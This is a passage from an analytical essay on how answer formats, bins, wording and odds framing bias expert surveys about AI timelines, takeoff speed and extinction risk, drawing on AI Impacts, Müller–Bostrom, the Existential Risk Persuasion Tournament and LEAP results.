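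Knowing a field seems to protect people from this effect much less than already having an opinion on the exact question. The development researchers knew a lot about field experiments but had no reason to have a forecast ready for HIV testing in Mozambique. The doctors knew a lot about symptoms and still rated them differently on the two lists. Bless, Bohner and colleagues (1992) found in *Asking Difficult Questions* that the range of the answer options has a larger effect when a question is harder, and it is very hard to estimate how long an unprecedented event such as AI takeoff will last.

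Many AI researchers have probably thought little about takeoff speed, so a survey of them is likely to include some with firm views and many who form an estimate on the spot. Those with firm views reduce the effect of the answer options but don't eliminate it. Suppose a third of the experts ignore the slider, and the rest shift their estimates as much as the forecasters did in the experiment by DellaVigna and colleagues. If both groups would give the same average on the narrow slider, the wide slider would raise the overall average by 50% instead of 75%.

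Researchers who kept only the experts who are confident in their answers could get stable estimates that are further from the truth. In the learning experiments by See and colleagues, confident people depended less on the bins. But DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate, and that expertise in the relevant field didn't improve accuracy. A person can be unaffected by a questionnaire's design because she has long held the same mistaken view.

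### Fluency with numbers

AI researchers are comfortable with probabilities, so they should be less likely than the average household to give answers that add up to 130% or to misread a list of negative numbers. Similar skill among economists may partly explain why their γ of 0.56 is lower than the households' values.

But a researcher who understands standard deviations may still not know whether a programme will raise test scores by 0.2 or 0.3. The development researchers gave the same forecasts in ordinary units as in standard deviations, so they apparently had no trouble with the numbers, but the slider's endpoints still affected their forecasts. The top decision analysts in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* also showed partition dependence.

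Glas and Hartmann found that professional economic forecasters, too, often round their probabilities. Correcting for this rounding raised the estimates of their uncertainty about inflation, growth and unemployment. A forecaster who rounds to the nearest 5% will turn a 2% chance of an extreme outcome into zero. In a takeoff survey that didn't ask for odds, rounding could lead many experts to give the fastest and slowest scenarios a probability of zero.

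Experts usually answer AI surveys alone and online, so no interviewer can question an odd reply. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* proposes a model for expert probabilities collected this way. In the model, a reported probability is a weighted average of the expert's own belief, the influence of the bins and two anchors from earlier answers. Even an AI researcher who is good at mathematics might type "20 years" for the arrival of HLMI and then let that number influence her next answer.

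Superforecasters, who have been highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments, may be the least likely to be affected by answer options, though their record doesn't prove that they are unaffected. They have more practice than most AI researchers at turning vague impressions into probabilities, and many of them probably compare several ways of dividing up a question before they answer. However, economists who had received feedback on their inflation forecasts for years still changed their distributions when the bins changed. Tournaments also usually score everyone on the same set of options, so a high ranking doesn't show whether a forecaster would have answered differently with other options.

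## Wording and format experiments inside AI surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts has tested whether question format changes the dates that AI researchers give for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Questions about takeoff speed are put to the same kind of people, so these results require less extrapolation than studies of students or households. Researchers who name the years themselves give dates about half as far away as those who assign probabilities to preset years. In a separate survey about extinction risk, a change of format was associated with a far larger difference in answers, but the participants were members of the public.

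### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of the two formats for the whole questionnaire. The fixed-probabilities group estimated how many years it would take for an outcome to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The fixed-years group estimated the chance of it happening within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. On the averaged gamma curves, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group and within 34 years in the fixed-years group.

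Grace and colleagues combine the two groups with equal weight, which gives 24 years, or 2047. If they had used only one format, they would have reported about 2040 or 2057, depending on the format. This gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The format doesn't explain that shift, though, because both surveys used both formats, and the date also moved significantly earlier within the fixed-probabilities group.

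The curve fitting doesn't explain the gap either. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the medians of the answers respondents typed in 2023. For HLMI, the longest fixed period was 40 years, not 50. Figures marked "about" in the table are straight-line estimates between two medians.

| Time from the survey | Chance of HLMI, fixed probabilities | Chance of HLMI, fixed years |
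| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 10% | not asked |
| 10 years | about 23% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | about 77% | 50% |
| 50 years | 90% | not asked |

The fixed-years group reached a 10% chance at 10 years and a 50% chance at 40 years, compared with 5 and 20 years in the other group. This twofold difference was present in the answers before any curve fitting.

The gamma distribution distorts some individual forecasts. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match three answers exactly. One person gave HLMI or a similar milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

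The effect has appeared repeatedly. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported it for every forecasting question in the 2016 survey of 352 respondents and in the earlier pilot studies. They called the two formats "logically equivalent", apart from sampling different points on a person's probability curve. In their statistical model, fixed probabilities shortened the estimated time to HLMI by about 29%, with a plausible range of 1% to 49%. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found a 57% reduction among researchers surveyed in 2019. When their model included both personal characteristics and survey features, the format was the only significant predictor of the date.

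AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but doesn't appear to have published the results. In October 2025, it still described them as "coming soon".

### How the choice of years could matter

The fixed-years format shows respondents three periods, which could influence them much as bins do. For HLMI, the periods divide the future into four parts: under 10 years, 10–20 years, 20–40 years, and later or never. Someone who gave each part equal probability would report a 25% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 75% within 40.

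In theory, asking about other periods could produce quite different answers. Suppose a researcher believes HLMI has a 23% chance of arriving within 10 years, and the weight on her own belief (*w*) is 0.83, as in the inflation surveys. If asked about periods of 10, 20 and 40 years, she would report a 23% chance within 10 years. If asked about periods of 2, 5 and 10 years, she would report 32%, because three of the four parts would lie within 10 years.

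However, this can't easily explain the gap that AI Impacts found, because the fixed-years group gave lower probabilities for all three periods, by 13 to 27 percentage points. If the fixed-probabilities answers show what researchers believe, their probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years are 23%, 50% and 77%. Equal shares would give 25%, 50% and 75%, which is almost the same. A researcher who took the middle period as a hint would also have settled on 20 years. Treating each period as a yes-or-no question and starting from 50% would have raised her answer for 10 years and lowered it for 40 years.

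The answers about automating every occupation fit even less well. The fixed-probabilities group gave a 10% chance of this within 40 years and a 50% chance within 70. The fixed-years group was asked about 10, 20 and 50 years, which are early by comparison and should have encouraged earlier predictions. But that group gave only a 10% chance within 50 years, while the other group's answers imply about 23%.

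The choice of years may still affect estimates for milestones that researchers expect soon. The fixed-years group gave a median chance of 50% that retail sales jobs would be automated within 20 years, the middle period offered. About 85% of the fixed-probabilities group thought the chance would reach 50% within 20 years or less. Someone who expected automation in eight years may have reconsidered after seeing that the shortest period offered was ten. Nobody seems to have tested this by randomly assigning different sets of years.

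Published descriptions of the 2016 survey differ on which time horizons it used. Grace and colleagues list 10, 25 and 50 years, whereas Zhang and colleagues say the HLMI question used 10, 20 and 40. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked new participants about 10, 20 and 50 years but used an easier definition of human-level AI, so comparing the two surveys can't isolate the effect of the longer horizon.

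### Whether the fixed-probabilities format brings dates forward

The distortion could also come from the format without printed years. A respondent who has to name a year may start from the present, imagine progress a few years ahead, and stop too early, which would fit the sampling explanation of anchoring. Her 10% answer could then become the starting point for her 50% and 90% answers.

The wording may also lead people to assume that HLMI will arrive. "How likely is it within 40 years?" leaves room for doubt that it ever will, while "how many years until it is 90% likely?" is only about when. The average answer to the 90% question was about 457,000 years. If Adamczewski's data record "never" as 100 million years, as the published analysis does, fewer than one person in 200 can have answered "never". But in the fixed-years group, at least 15% of people gave HLMI a chance of 10% or less within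 40 years, and some of them presumably doubted that it would ever be 90% likely.

A survey about a different AI milestone gives this explanation some support but found no overall gap. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI would be able to perceive and feel from a point of view of its own. Half the questions gave dates (2024, 2034 and 2100), and the other half gave probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%). After curve fitting, the median forecasts from the two formats didn't differ significantly (*p* = 0.882).

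The AI researchers' original answers do differ between the two formats for distant dates. With fixed dates, their median probability for 2100 was 70%. With fixed probabilities, their median date for a 90% chance was also 2100. Respondents couldn't select "never" in the fixed-probabilities format, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made those forecasts too early. When asked separately, the researchers gave an average chance of 29% that AI would never have such experiences, and someone who gives that answer can't consistently name a year by which the chance reaches 90%.

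These medians don't clearly show whether the middle of the forecast also moved. The fixed-dates group gave 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. Linear interpolation puts its 50% date at 2071, while interpolation on a logarithmic scale of years from the survey puts it at about 2055. The other group gave 2050. The result suggests that the two formats don't always produce the halving AI Impacts found, but the topic, the years and the method of analysis also differed.

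Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, and it will take time to find out from outcomes. If AI reaches a milestone sooner than both groups predicted, the fixed-probabilities group will have been closer, but any format that produced earlier dates would have had the same advantage. A fair test would need many milestones, including some that took longer than expected.

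The uncertainty about accuracy also affects comparisons between surveys. According to Grace and colleagues, other recent surveys of HLMI dates had used fixed probabilities. Readers who compare them with the combined AI Impacts forecast may mistake a difference in format for a difference in opinion. The AI Impacts takeoff questions name the years, so the HLMI results raise the question of whether asking for durations would produce faster takeoff estimates, though nobody has tested this.

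### All tasks and all occupations

The 2023 survey contains an even larger gap, which comes from how the event was described rather than from the answer options. AI Impacts asked some participants when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

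The gap between the estimates for tasks and occupations can't be due to the format, because it appears within each format. In the fixed-probabilities groups, where the answer fields were the same, the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. In the fixed-years groups, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, participants had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They had also named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, most often one in computing or mathematics. Thinking about these difficult cases may have made full automation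 seem further away. Some people may also have thought that occupations involve more physical work than tasks do, or that full automation requires employers to adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

The survey included a third way of estimating when human-level AI will arrive. Participants said how much of the progress needed for human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues extrapolated from that pace and got a median of 19 years. This is close to the forecast for tasks and far from the one for occupations, but it doesn't account for acceleration and covers only the participants' own areas.

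Adamczewski regards tasks and occupations as two descriptions of the same event and prefers to combine their forecasts, which moves the 50% date to 2073. One reason is that people who cite the survey tend to choose the earlier date. Among 20 publications citing it, Adamczewski found six that gave only the date for tasks, one that gave both dates, and 13 that gave neither. Combining the forecasts gives readers a single date to quote, but that date could be misleading if participants understood the two descriptions as different events.

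How respondents interpret HLMI matters for takeoff speed because the AI Impacts questions about takeoff start from HLMI. Someone who pictures machines in a laboratory that can do every task will measure takeoff from an earlier point than someone who pictures machines that have replaced every worker. Changing the answer options would not correct that misunderstanding.

### A poll with four categories

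The way people read a 2016 poll on superintelligence shows how much a list of broad categories can hide. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes how Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The poll quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Of the 193 fellows, 80 replied:

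| Answer | Share | Number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni reported the results in the *MIT Technology Review* article *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that experts were worried. Russell, a computer scientist who has argued that advanced AI could be dangerous, had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so that answer evidently didn't mean that the respondent saw no threat.

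The third category covers both 26 years and 500 years, so two people who chose it could disagree by a factor of nearly 20. It also doesn't show how unsure a person is about her answer. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. Someone with those beliefs would probably have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, since HLMI is an easier milestone than superintelligence, and the results would not have shown that she gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years.

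These problems arise because the categories limited what the poll could record. The poll can't show whether the categories also influenced anyone's judgement, because everyone saw the same ones. A question about timing also doesn't measure how dangerous people think superintelligence would be. An expert could expect it in 60 years and still believe that preparing for it will take most of that time.

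### Three questions about extinction

AI Impacts also varied the wording of a question about the worst outcomes. Each participant gave a probability for one of three versions, all of which referred to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table gives the results for 2023.

| Cause and time limit in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
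| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The medians look stable, but the second result is odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction this way shouldn't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Rounding could explain the medians, because many people choose 5% or 10% and a small shift can move the median from one to the other. But the means differ by more than chance would easily produce, and they differed in the same direction in 2022 (20.5% against 15.7%). One explanation, from support theory, is that naming a specific cause may bring to mind a story that people don't think of when they read the general question.

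Adding a 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Either researchers think nearly all the risk falls within those 100 years, or they paid little attention to the limit. If they overlooked it, they might also overlook the difference between "within 2 years" and "within 5 years" in a takeoff question, unless they saw both periods side by side.

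All three versions asked for a single percentage, so they test the wording rather than the format. Another question in the survey, which comes closer to testing format, had participants divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9% in 2023, below the 16.2% from the general extinction question. Equal shares would be 20% with five outcomes and 50% with a yes-or-no question, so the linear model predicts a lower answer with five outcomes. The gap of 7.2 points implies a *w* of 0.76, within the range from the inflation experiment.

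That agreement is probably a coincidence. In 2022, the two means were 14% and 15.7%, which would imply a *w* of 0.94. With a *w* of 0.76, nobody could report less than 12% on the yes-or-no question, but at least half the researchers reported 5% or less. The questions also describe slightly different outcomes. In 2023, the median was 5% for both questions, so the format made no visible difference to the typical answer.

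### Percentages and odds

By far the largest effect in this field comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster 1%.

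The institute also surveyed the public. In the tournament's main report, the median estimates from a sample of 912 college graduates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read examples of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then gave their own estimates by filling in X in "1 in X". The new medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

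The cause of the change is unclear because the examples and the format changed together. The examples of rare events may have anchored the estimates or helped people understand how small a probability can be. The "1 in X" format could also have affected the estimates by making tiny numbers easier to write. People were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the list of rare events as a hint that their first answers were too high.

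A later experiment suggests that the examples mattered. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that the team repeated the survey without the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger thinks they may have been badly calibrated or just wanted to say that the risk was very low. The second explanation is similar to one for the slider experiment by DellaVigna and colleagues, in which people who vaguely thought an effect was small may have picked whatever position looked small.

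Percentages can also stand for a vague impression. Karger mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave about 15% as an optimistic estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. If some survey respondents use 2% or 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth mentioning", those figures aren't precise probabilities.

That doesn't make the odds more accurate. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, the institute's description of its research plans, notes that people often treat very small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. The "1 in X" format also causes errors. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some readers take 1 in 700 to be a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A person who made this mistake and wanted to report a serious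 risk would write a very large X. It seems unlikely that most college graduates did this, but some of the tiny estimates could come from this mistake.

### Whether the odds result applies to AI researchers

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, argued in the October 2025 FAQ that this result is unlikely to be a big problem for them. One of her reasons is that the effect is extreme and surprising, and researchers have observed it only once. The experiment with fewer examples adds some evidence, but it came from the same team and the same public sample, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

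Grace also argues that if people who answer 5% mean less than 1%, it is unclear what those who answer 10% or 50% mean. Grace thinks it would be strange if many researchers truly believed the risk was above 10% but few believed it was around 5%. I think this argument is weaker than it looks. Researchers could be split between those who consider extinction a serious possibility and those who consider it remote, with only the second group using 5% loosely. Opinion about AI is sometimes split this way. Adamczewski found one cluster of forecasts near zero and another near 100% for the automation of all occupations by 2100.

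A third argument is that people who have thought about AI risk for longer should have compared it with other rare events, so if such comparisons drastically lowered estimates, theirs should be lower. In the survey, their estimates were similar or somewhat higher. This is good evidence that further thought doesn't usually reduce researchers' estimates to one in many millions. But people who worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, which could hide a smaller reduction. People can also discuss AI risk at length without comparing it with lightning or presidential births.

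Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about how far the result applies to experts. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters were more fluent with probabilities. Another commenter agreed but said that an effect of six orders of magnitude could shrink greatly and still be enormous. If the odds format lowered an expert's estimate by a factor of only 1,000, a 2% risk would become 1 in 50,000.

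Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the tournament didn't materially change either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. This is some evidence that experts' opinions are stable, but it isn't evidence about question formats, because a person can resist an opponent's arguments and still give a different number when a question offers different examples.

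For takeoff speed, the odds result is most relevant to outcomes that experts consider very unlikely, such as a takeoff within a week. It is much less relevant to whether another format would change a median estimate of five years to two or ten. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute hadn't yet tried the examples and odds on experts or superforecasters, and no published test appears to have followed. Such a test would have to vary the examples and the format separately. One commenter suggested showing some people rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning, and others more common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die.

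## The published questions on takeoff speed

Few surveys have asked AI experts about takeoff speed directly. AI Impacts asked researchers three questions about it in 2016, 2022 and 2023, one of which closely resembles a question from 2012. Newer surveys mostly ask how far AI will have advanced by 2030 or how much it will speed up AI research. The answers are relevant to takeoff speed, but they don't translate directly into an estimate of the time from HLMI to vastly superhuman AI.

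### Two years and thirty years after HLMI

The time limits in the AI Impacts questions go back at least to a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports the results. The survey asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30 years. Respondents chose percentages from a menu in one-point steps. The median answers from all 170 respondents, most of whom had attended conferences on general AI or the philosophy of AI, were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years. For the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, the medians were 5% and 50%. The 30-year answer depended heavily on who replied, although everyone used the same answer format.

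AI Impacts kept the two time limits. In its questionnaire, reprinted with AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point. One question is how likely it then is that machine intelligence will make technology worldwide improve dramatically faster, with a tenfold speed-up given as an example. Another is how likely it is that machines will be "vastly better than humans at all professions", meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. Respondents type one percentage for "within two years" and one for "within thirty years". Grace and colleagues give these medians, with the number of answers in brackets:

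| Event | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| The same within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| Vastly superhuman AI within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| The same within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

Researchers considered a dramatic acceleration of technology more likely than vastly superhuman AI at both time limits. This is odd because new drugs and factories take time, so one might expect AI to become vastly superhuman first. Perhaps researchers think that many machines at the HLMI level would be enough to transform technology. They may also have read the question loosely, since the factor of ten is only an example and someone could call a threefold increase dramatic.

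The other question also has a problem, because a machine that is no more capable than a person but costs a hundredth as much would count as vastly better. HLMI is already cheaper than human workers by definition, so a respondent who expects computing costs to keep falling could give a high probability without expecting a large gain in intelligence. Neither problem comes from the answer options, and changing the time limits wouldn't fix them.

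The time limits create a different problem. They are so far apart that a respondent's two answers barely constrain her median. The answers also don't show how likely she thinks a takeoff lasting days or months is, though many arguments about fast takeoff concern takeoffs that short. She could type 10% for "within two years" because she thinks a one-week takeoff is a real possibility, or because she expects steady progress that might just finish in time.

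The percentages may also lean towards 50% if respondents treat each time limit as a yes-or-no question. In the linear model, such a respondent can't report less than (1 − *w*)/2, so an answer of 10% requires a *w* of at least 0.8. With the value of 0.83 from the inflation surveys, the 10% for vastly superhuman AI within two years would correspond to a belief of about 2%. Even a modest bias could make a very fast takeoff look about five times as likely as researchers believe it is. The other three medians for 2023 would change much less proportionally, from 20% to 14%, from 60% to 62%, and from 80% to 86%.

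There is another reason for some suspicion of the 10% figure. It has been the median in all four surveys, although Müller and Bostrom used less demanding definitions of both the starting point and the end point. Their HLMI only had to do most professions as well as a typical human, and their later machines only had to surpass people in most professions, not all. These two differences may have offset each other. But some respondents may also use 10% as loosely as others seem to use 2% or 5% for extinction, and so give the same answer to quite different questions.

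### An argument and five bands

AI Impacts used another format for its remaining takeoff question. Respondents read an argument that, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. Over less than five years, this feedback loop "could" make progress more than ten times faster. Respondents then say how likely they find the argument to be broadly correct. On its results page, AI Impacts gives the share of people who chose each option:

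| Option | 2016 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% |

The median answer was "about even chance" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2016, 49% of respondents chose one of the two options below it, so the median would have been "unlikely" if a few more of the 232 had done the same. If answers are spread evenly within each band, the underlying median was about 41% in 2016 and 44% in 2022.

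Opinion also shifted in a way that the unchanged median doesn't show. The share choosing "likely" rose by nine percentage points, while the shares at both ends fell by five. Chance alone would not easily produce a difference this large between the two distributions.

The 2022 answers support two opposite summaries. AI Impacts notes that 54% of respondents considered the argument at least about as likely as not, but 67% also considered it no more than about as likely as not. Both figures include the respondents who chose the middle band, and nobody can tell how many of them put the probability above 50%.

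The lowest band, from 0% to 20%, is especially uninformative. One in five respondents chose it in 2022, but someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is nearly impossible would choose the same answer as someone who gives it a one-in-six chance.

The options could also influence judgement, though a designer has less freedom with them than with a list of durations, because a probability scale has to run from 0% to 100%. The designer still chooses where to divide the scale, and here the middle option is the natural answer for somebody with no opinion. Respondents also read an argument for an intelligence explosion and none against it, which may have raised their answers whatever the options were.

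Using words and numbers together was sensible, because respondents don't have to guess what "unlikely" means. But Grace and colleagues mistakenly reversed the bands on a chart in the journal version of their paper, putting "quite likely" beside 0–20% and "quite unlikely" beside 81–100%. The questionnaire has them in the correct order.

### Comparing the two formats at five years

The argument refers to a period of less than five years, while researchers answered the other question about technological progress for two and 30 years. To compare them, we have to estimate what researchers would have said about five years. Their medians imply only that the figure would be between 20% and 80%. Fitting a curve narrows this range but requires an assumption.

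The Weibull distribution is a common choice for waiting times. It gives the probability that an event has happened by time *t* as:

*F*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

Here λ stretches or compresses the curve in time, and *k* determines whether the event becomes more or less likely per year as time passes. (This λ is unrelated to the one in Suleymanov's model.) Two points determine both parameters. With 20% at two years and 80% at 30 years, *k* is 0.73 and λ is 15.6 years, so the probability at five years is 35%. Because *k* is below 1, the chance per year is highest just after HLMI and then declines.

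Other curves through the same points give other answers:

| Curve | Dramatic acceleration within 5 years | Median time to it | Vastly superhuman AI within 5 years | Median time to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 26% | 16 years | 15% | 24 years |
| Weibull | 35% | 9.5 years | 20% | 21 years |
| Log-normal | 39% | 7.7 years | 22% | 19 years |

A probability of 35% falls in the "unlikely (21–40%)" band, one band below the median answer to the argument. All three curves give a figure below 41%, though the log-normal curve comes close. The 35% is about nine points below the 44% estimated from the bands, and a change of format could easily produce a gap of that size.

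The questions differ in content, so it would be a mistake to call the difference in answers a format effect. The argument is about what a feedback loop could do, so a respondent might be 80% sure that it is broadly correct and still doubt that the acceleration will happen. It also starts from AI doing nearly all research and development, and doesn't mention HLMI. Grace and colleagues caption a chart of the answers as if the five years started with HLMI, but AI could take over most research before it can do every other task, or some time after it can. The comparison also combines medians from partly different groups of people, and the respondent who gives the median answer for two years may not give the median answer for 30.

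The calculation shows that the answers to the two questions are roughly compatible. A median band of "quite likely" or "quite unlikely" would have been hard to reconcile with the typed percentages. But the calculation would not reveal a distortion of ten points in either question.

### Why stable answers can still be biased

Grace and colleagues describe the takeoff answers as remarkably stable since 2016. Over the same period, the surveyed researchers' forecasts for HLMI moved much earlier, mostly between 2022 and 2023. This contrast does not by itself show that opinions on takeoff are firmer than opinions on timing, or that the takeoff questions measure opinions reliably.

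AI Impacts asked the takeoff questions in the same words each time, with the same two time limits and the same five bands. If these choices influenced the answers in 2016, they probably did in 2023 as well, so consistent results don't rule out a bias. To find this kind of bias, AI Impacts would have had to change the format for some respondents, as it did for the questions about dates.

Rounding may add to the impression of stability. People who type percentages favour multiples of ten, so a median can stay at exactly 20% while many respondents change their minds, then jump by ten points when a few more do. This may explain the size of the only change in a median, from 50% to 60% for vastly superhuman AI within 30 years.

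Most respondents probably hadn't thought about takeoff for long. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI or something similar would arrive, and 10.3% said the same about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. AI Impacts estimated that the whole survey took a median of 16 minutes. Time limits and answer bands should matter most under these conditions, because people have to produce a number quickly and have none ready.

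### Three scenarios for 2030

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys the same people every month. Its 339 experts come from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In the first survey, in the summer of 2025, the panel read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, called "slow progress", "moderate progress" and "rapid progress". Panelists estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as "best matching the general level of AI progress". On average, the experts gave 28% to slow and 23% to rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

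This question starts from 2025 rather than from HLMI, so it isn't about takeoff as AI Impacts understands it. It is still relevant because, in the rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. A world that matched this scenario would be well into what many people call takeoff.

The slow scenario also includes substantial progress. AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and it can plan and book a week's family holiday as well as a good travel agent. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than most people. Scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from laboratories run by humans. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it, and a capability counts only if it is reliable and costs no more than a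 suitable professional's salary.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objects that the slowest scenario is already very ambitious. Bouchard thinks it describes something close to artificial general intelligence, and that the list of scenarios should have started with a world in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly. Respondents also couldn't choose "none of these". Bouchard worries that such a list anchors even sophisticated respondents.

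Connacher Murphy, the LEAP report's first author, replied in a personal capacity that the words "best matching" mean the slow scenario also covers anything slower. Murphy thinks the panelists could understand this. Murphy also argued that a longer list would have covered more possibilities but tired respondents, causing other errors, and added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, made a similar defence but conceded that the list could have included an option for progress slower than all three scenarios.

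Both sides have a point because they are describing different effects. The wording "best matching" helps with the limit on which answers can be recorded. An expert who expects stagnation has an option to choose, and the only loss is that readers can't distinguish her from someone who expects exactly the slow scenario. But the list may still change her judgement. If respondents assume that the middle scenario is what informed people expect, a list that starts higher should lead to higher forecasts, even among people who fully understand the instructions.

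Tereick also argued that the answers don't suggest a large effect, since most respondents don't seem to have treated the slow scenario as a high bar. This is weak evidence because, as Bouchard replied, answers to one version of a question can't show how people would have answered another. The television viewers who saw only the high range also gave plausible answers.

The disagreement about how ambitious the slow scenario is makes the results harder to interpret. A panelist who thinks AI can already do these things and chooses "slow" is predicting almost no progress, so for that panelist the list does include stagnation, whereas Bouchard would be predicting a revolution by making the same choice. The label adds to the problem because it cues respondents on how to feel about the description. One commenter suggested defining slow progress as no significant improvement over 2025, and asking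 separately what AI can do now.

The slow scenario's standard for freelance software work no longer looks remote. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people about three hours. Models succeed half the time on considerably longer tasks. Bouchard's doubts about household robots may hold up better. In December 2025, the forecast on Metaculus for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. Still, a list of options can bias respondents' answers even if one of the options turns out to be right, because the bias is the difference between those answers and what respondents would have said without the list.

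### Panel shares and probabilities

*Introducing LEAP*, the project's announcement, originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario. Bouchard compares this to an election forecast, where predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that she has a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its report and the announcement by early December 2025. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the new wording, in which the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

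A predicted share mixes an expert's uncertainty about AI with her expectations about the panel. Let *p* be her probability that progress will be rapid, *a* the share of panelists she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share she expects to choose it if it isn't. Her best forecast of the average share is then:

predicted share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

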